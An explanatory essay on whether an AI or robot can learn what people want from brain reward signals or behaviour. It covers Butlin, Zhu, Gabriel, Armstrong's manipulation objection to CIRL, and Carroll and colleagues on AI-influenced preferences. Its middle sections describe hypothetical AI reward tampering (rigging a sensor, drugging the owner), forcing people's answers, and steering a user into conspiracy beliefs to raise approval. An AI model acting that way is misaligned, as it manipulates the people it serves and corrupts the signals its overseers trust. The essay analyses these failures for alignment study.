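A robot could try to learn what the brain treats as rewarding, instead of reading its response to each surprise. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (Butlin, 2021) assesses this idea. Butlin defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. Ice cream, books and particular friends aren't part of the reward function, because people have to learn to value them.

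Butlin judges any target by whether a life that scored highly by it would be good for the person. There are reasons for optimism. If social reward requires real friendships and family relationships, a high-scoring life would include those, along with plenty of food and little physical suffering. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing, but psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn, explore and play for their own sake. Some theorists explain this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a high-scoring life would also include learning and developing one's abilities.

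Butlin also gives three reasons for doubt:

- The boundary of the learner is unclear. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the learner, but people's brains generate their own reward signals. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concludes that the learner is something like a small agent inside the mind. From that agent's point of view, electrical stimulation of the brain could provide a life full of reward.
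- The link between pleasure and reward is uncertain. If pleasure simply is reward, any very pleasant life scores highly, including a simulated one. If pleasure is only a signal of reward or one kind of reward, this doesn't follow.
- People may not have a single reward function. The brain seems to learn values through several systems, which might use different reward functions, and reinforcement learning may not be a good model of human choice at all.

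The simulated life comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined an "experience machine" that could stimulate a person's brain to give them any experiences they liked. Someone inside could feel as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend while doing neither. Nozick thought people would have reasons to refuse the machine, because they want to do things and not only feel as if they were doing them. Many philosophers agree that life in the machine would not be good, and Butlin takes it as a warning sign if a target would score such a life highly.

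People might refuse partly out of caution about an unfamiliar machine, so the thought experiment doesn't prove that only real achievements matter. It still poses a problem for measurement, because a sensor inside the brain would give the same reading for a real friend and for a perfect simulation of one. If a person would refuse the machine when asked, a robot that connected them to it to raise the readings would be overriding what they want, whichever theory of a good life is correct.

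### From a brain signal to a person's interests

Zhu asks when brain data can legitimately support a claim about what is good for someone, and gives four conditions:

- The signal has to track a specific quantity, such as the value of an option, across tasks and people.
- Researchers have to rule out other models that fit the same data but imply something different about the person's welfare, or at least acknowledge them.
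- Anyone who draws a conclusion about welfare has to say what standard of welfare they are using and defend it.
- Anyone who bases a policy on the data has to explain how it would work in practice, including whether it is fair and protects privacy.

A perfect decoder would satisfy only the first of these. To show what is left, Zhu uses a model in which a person has long-run and short-run interests. The value that drives their choice is

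λ · (long-run value) + (1 − λ) · (short-run value)

where λ is between 0 and 1. Say that a late cup of coffee is worth −1 in the long run, because the person will sleep badly, and 2 in the short run. With λ at 0.8 the cup is worth −0.4 and they decline it. If the smell lowers λ to 0.5, it is worth 0.5 and they drink it. A decoder could report both numbers, and even λ, without settling whether the person was mistaken to drink the coffee or too strict with themselves before.

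Zhu argues that in addiction, brain data can strengthen the case that a cue caused a lapse but can't determine whether giving up completely is better than controlled use. Zhu also warns that an AI system that maximised activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, could push people towards high short-run reward but low long-run welfare. The paper is a conceptual argument by an undergraduate and reports no experiment. It draws on neuroscience to reach the same conclusion as Kahneman and colleagues, that a measurement can guide action only after someone has chosen a standard.

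### Behaviour can miss a person's interests too

Behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide to what a person wants. Sotala describes a test in which a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A robot that took this choice at face value would infer that they prefer two treats to five. Measuring their disappointment would correct that inference.

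Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues more broadly against relying on revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from behaviour, and cites CIRL as an example of this approach. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. People who have had few opportunities may come to want little, so a robot that served their preferences would help keep them deprived. Behaviour also reveals little about what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

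A CIRL robot doesn't have to assume that every choice shows what a person wants, because its human model can treat some choices as mistakes. But its designers must then decide which choices are mistakes, and Zhu says brain data can't settle that. Gabriel's objections would also apply to a pleasure sensor. A smoker may enjoy the cigarette, a bully may enjoy the cruelty, and a person who has learned to expect little may be sincerely content with little.

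One alternative Gabriel considers is to use the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well. This would remove many errors, but a well-informed person can still want to harm themselves or someone else. Another is to promote people's well-being, including health, security and relationships, but this raises the question of how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Gabriel favours principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

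Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and reject preferences as the basis for alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from values and reasons, and that some values have no common scale. Someone choosing between a career abroad and caring for a parent may have no number in their head for either option. A decoder that produced one anyway would be measuring something else, perhaps which option they were thinking about more.

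"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than aim to satisfy a person's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. CIRL would still have a use, because the paper accepts reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to compare everything on a single scale. Choosing between coffee and tea is probably such a task. A good assistant would still have to find out which drink a person wants, but that answer alone wouldn't settle what it should do.

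### When the reading is the reward

Whatever the sensor measures, a robot rewarded for high readings can raise them by doing what the person likes or by acting directly on the sensor or the person's brain. The second method is called reward tampering.

Suppose the drinks robot doesn't know whether its owner prefers coffee or tea. It can serve one cup, and its reward is the sensor reading, which is 1 if the owner is pleased and 0 otherwise. Guessing earns 0.5 on average. If the robot can instead rig the sensor to always show 1, or add a drug that makes anyone feel pleased, it earns 1 every time. A better decoder would detect the rigged sensor, but it would still report that the drugged owner is pleased, because they are. The experiments in which simulated robot arms learned from replayed EEG couldn't have revealed this problem, since nothing the arms did affected the recordings.

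The incentive changes if the reading is only evidence about theta. The robot's model then has to give the probability of a signal z for each theta and for each action a that the robot might have taken:

P(z | θ, a)

A reading from an untouched sensor is more likely under one theta than another. If the robot has rigged the sensor, "pleased" is certain under every theta, so the robot loses information it needs and Bayes' rule leaves its belief at 0.5. The same is true of the drug. If the sensor is right 75 per cent of the time, a robot that reads the untouched sensor before it serves can expect 0.75, but one that corrupts the reading first can expect only 0.5.

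Such a robot also can't steer its belief towards a convenient answer. After an untampered reading, the probability it assigns to coffee is 0.75 half the time and 0.25 the other half, which averages to the 0.5 it started with. Under the robot's own model, the expected belief after any Bayesian update equals the belief before it, a property that makes the belief a martingale. The robot may still give its owner something pleasant, but only because it believes the owner values it.

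### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from irrationality, has argued that CIRL would still give robots a reason to manipulate people. In his example, a robot has to deliver something to a person's home or office, and going to the office takes more energy. If the robot's rule is that the person wants home delivery whenever they say so, it will make them say "home delivery" if it can.

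For example, suppose the two deliveries are equally likely to be right, the right one is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the energy used on the office trip subtracts 0.2.

| | Asks honestly | Forces the answer "home" |
|---|---|---|
| What the person says defines what is right | 0.9 | 1 |
| What the person says is evidence of a fixed preference | 0.9 | 0.5 |

An honest question leads to home delivery half the time, worth 1, and office delivery the other half, worth 0.8. Forcing people to answer "home" is better only if giving that answer makes home delivery right for them. If they already had a preference, the forced answer gives no information about it, and half of the home deliveries go to people who wanted office delivery.

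A critic replied to Armstrong that in the usual Bayesian approach, preferences exist before the robot acts and cause what people say. On this view, the robot benefits from manipulation only if its designers tell it directly how to update, or if their model makes the preferences depend on the robot's actions. The critic argued that this holds even if the model is wrong. A robot that wrongly believes people always report their preferences truthfully also believes that it can't change those reports, so it has no reason to try.

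Armstrong answered that the behaviour could look the same anyway. If someone at gunpoint says they are perfectly happy, a robot that assumes people are rational and truthful will conclude that the person loves being threatened, and will threaten them again to please them.

The critic is right about the robot's incentive, and CIRL as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it belongs in the second row of the table, because θ is fixed before play begins. Armstrong is right that a person may not benefit from the difference. With a sensor, the equivalent mistake is to leave the action out of P(z | θ, a). If the robot's model omits the fact that brain stimulation produces pleasure in everyone, the robot will treat the reading as evidence of a strong preference for brain stimulation and provide more of it. Treating a signal as evidence protects people only to the extent that the robot's model captures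 how its own actions affect the signal. The critic agreed that a good model of how observations relate to preferences is very difficult to build, and Armstrong had not yet seen a decent one.

### Preferences that the robot can change

The reply to Armstrong depends on a fixed theta. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its co-authors include Russell and Dragan, who helped to create CIRL. In the paper's model, theta can change at every step, partly because of what the AI system does. Theta stands for the person's whole cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate things, including beliefs and emotions. A perfect decoder of human state would read something very close to this theta.

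Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates this at first and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores it 100 at each later step. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An accurate live reading of his approval would reward the system for doing so, even though nobody has tampered with the sensor and his approval is genuine.

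Scoring everything by the person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and keeps encouraging him even after he finds that he hates the life, which he scores at −10 per step.

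Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by changing the person |
| The person's at the end | It has even more freedom to change them |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences or make the person miserable |
| The one they would have had without the system | It can't help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
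| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Doing nothing is often the only option left |
| The person's at the next step only | It may offer clickbait, and is less capable |
| One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every possible one, all of which must prefer the result to inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

Changing how far ahead the system plans reduces some kinds of influence but makes others worse. Clickbait, for example, brings an immediate reward and a later loss of trust, so short-sighted planning encourages it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

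Their examples are simple and deliberately stark, but they count against both behaviour and measurement as a source of the robot's objective. A CIRL robot with a fixed theta sees no benefit in changing a person's preferences, because in its model they can't change. It may still change them by accident and then misread the result. For example, its owner might take tea on three mornings, get used to coffee because the robot keeps making it, and then take coffee on five. With the prior and beta used before, the robot's belief that they prefer coffee reaches 0.982, the same as if they had just taken coffee twice. The robot would conclude that they had probably preferred coffee all along. A perfect measurement of their enjoyment would show more accurately that they now like coffee, but it wouldn't help decide whether the robot should have changed them.

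Asking or measuring can change preferences too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that people often form a preference when someone asks for it. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are identical. After a difficult choice, people tend to value the option they chose more highly than before, and brain-imaging studies have found lasting changes in how the brain represents its value. A brain signal is therefore not an independent check on behaviour if earlier behaviour helped to shape it. Kanwal and Tran conclude that developers should aim to control how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, limiting manipulation and leaving people room to reflect on what they want. This again requires a standard for telling good influence from bad.

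### Consent and mental privacy

A sensor also gives the robot's operator access to states that a person might prefer to keep private, and the rules on this are recent and uneven. In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which asks governments to require explicit opt-in or another legal basis for collecting such data, except in life-threatening emergencies. It covers heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking as well as brain signals when they can reveal mental states. It says workers must be free to opt out at any time, and governments should address systems that respond to brain signals in a closed loop, as a robot with a live sensor would. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the Recommendation is not legally binding. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy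 law, according to Antonopoulos's *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (November 2026), but Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) lists four states with laws on neural data: Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut. Route Fifty's *States pass privacy laws to protect brain data collected by devices* (2025) reports that Colorado and Montana require express consent before a company collects or uses it. Connecticut's definition, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, includes only measurements of the central nervous system, so it would cover an EEG headset but apparently not a wristband that infers stress from the skin. Solove's *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) argues that protecting neural data is not enough to protect the privacy of the mind, and a CIRL robot that infers what people want from ordinary behaviour would not need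 neural data.
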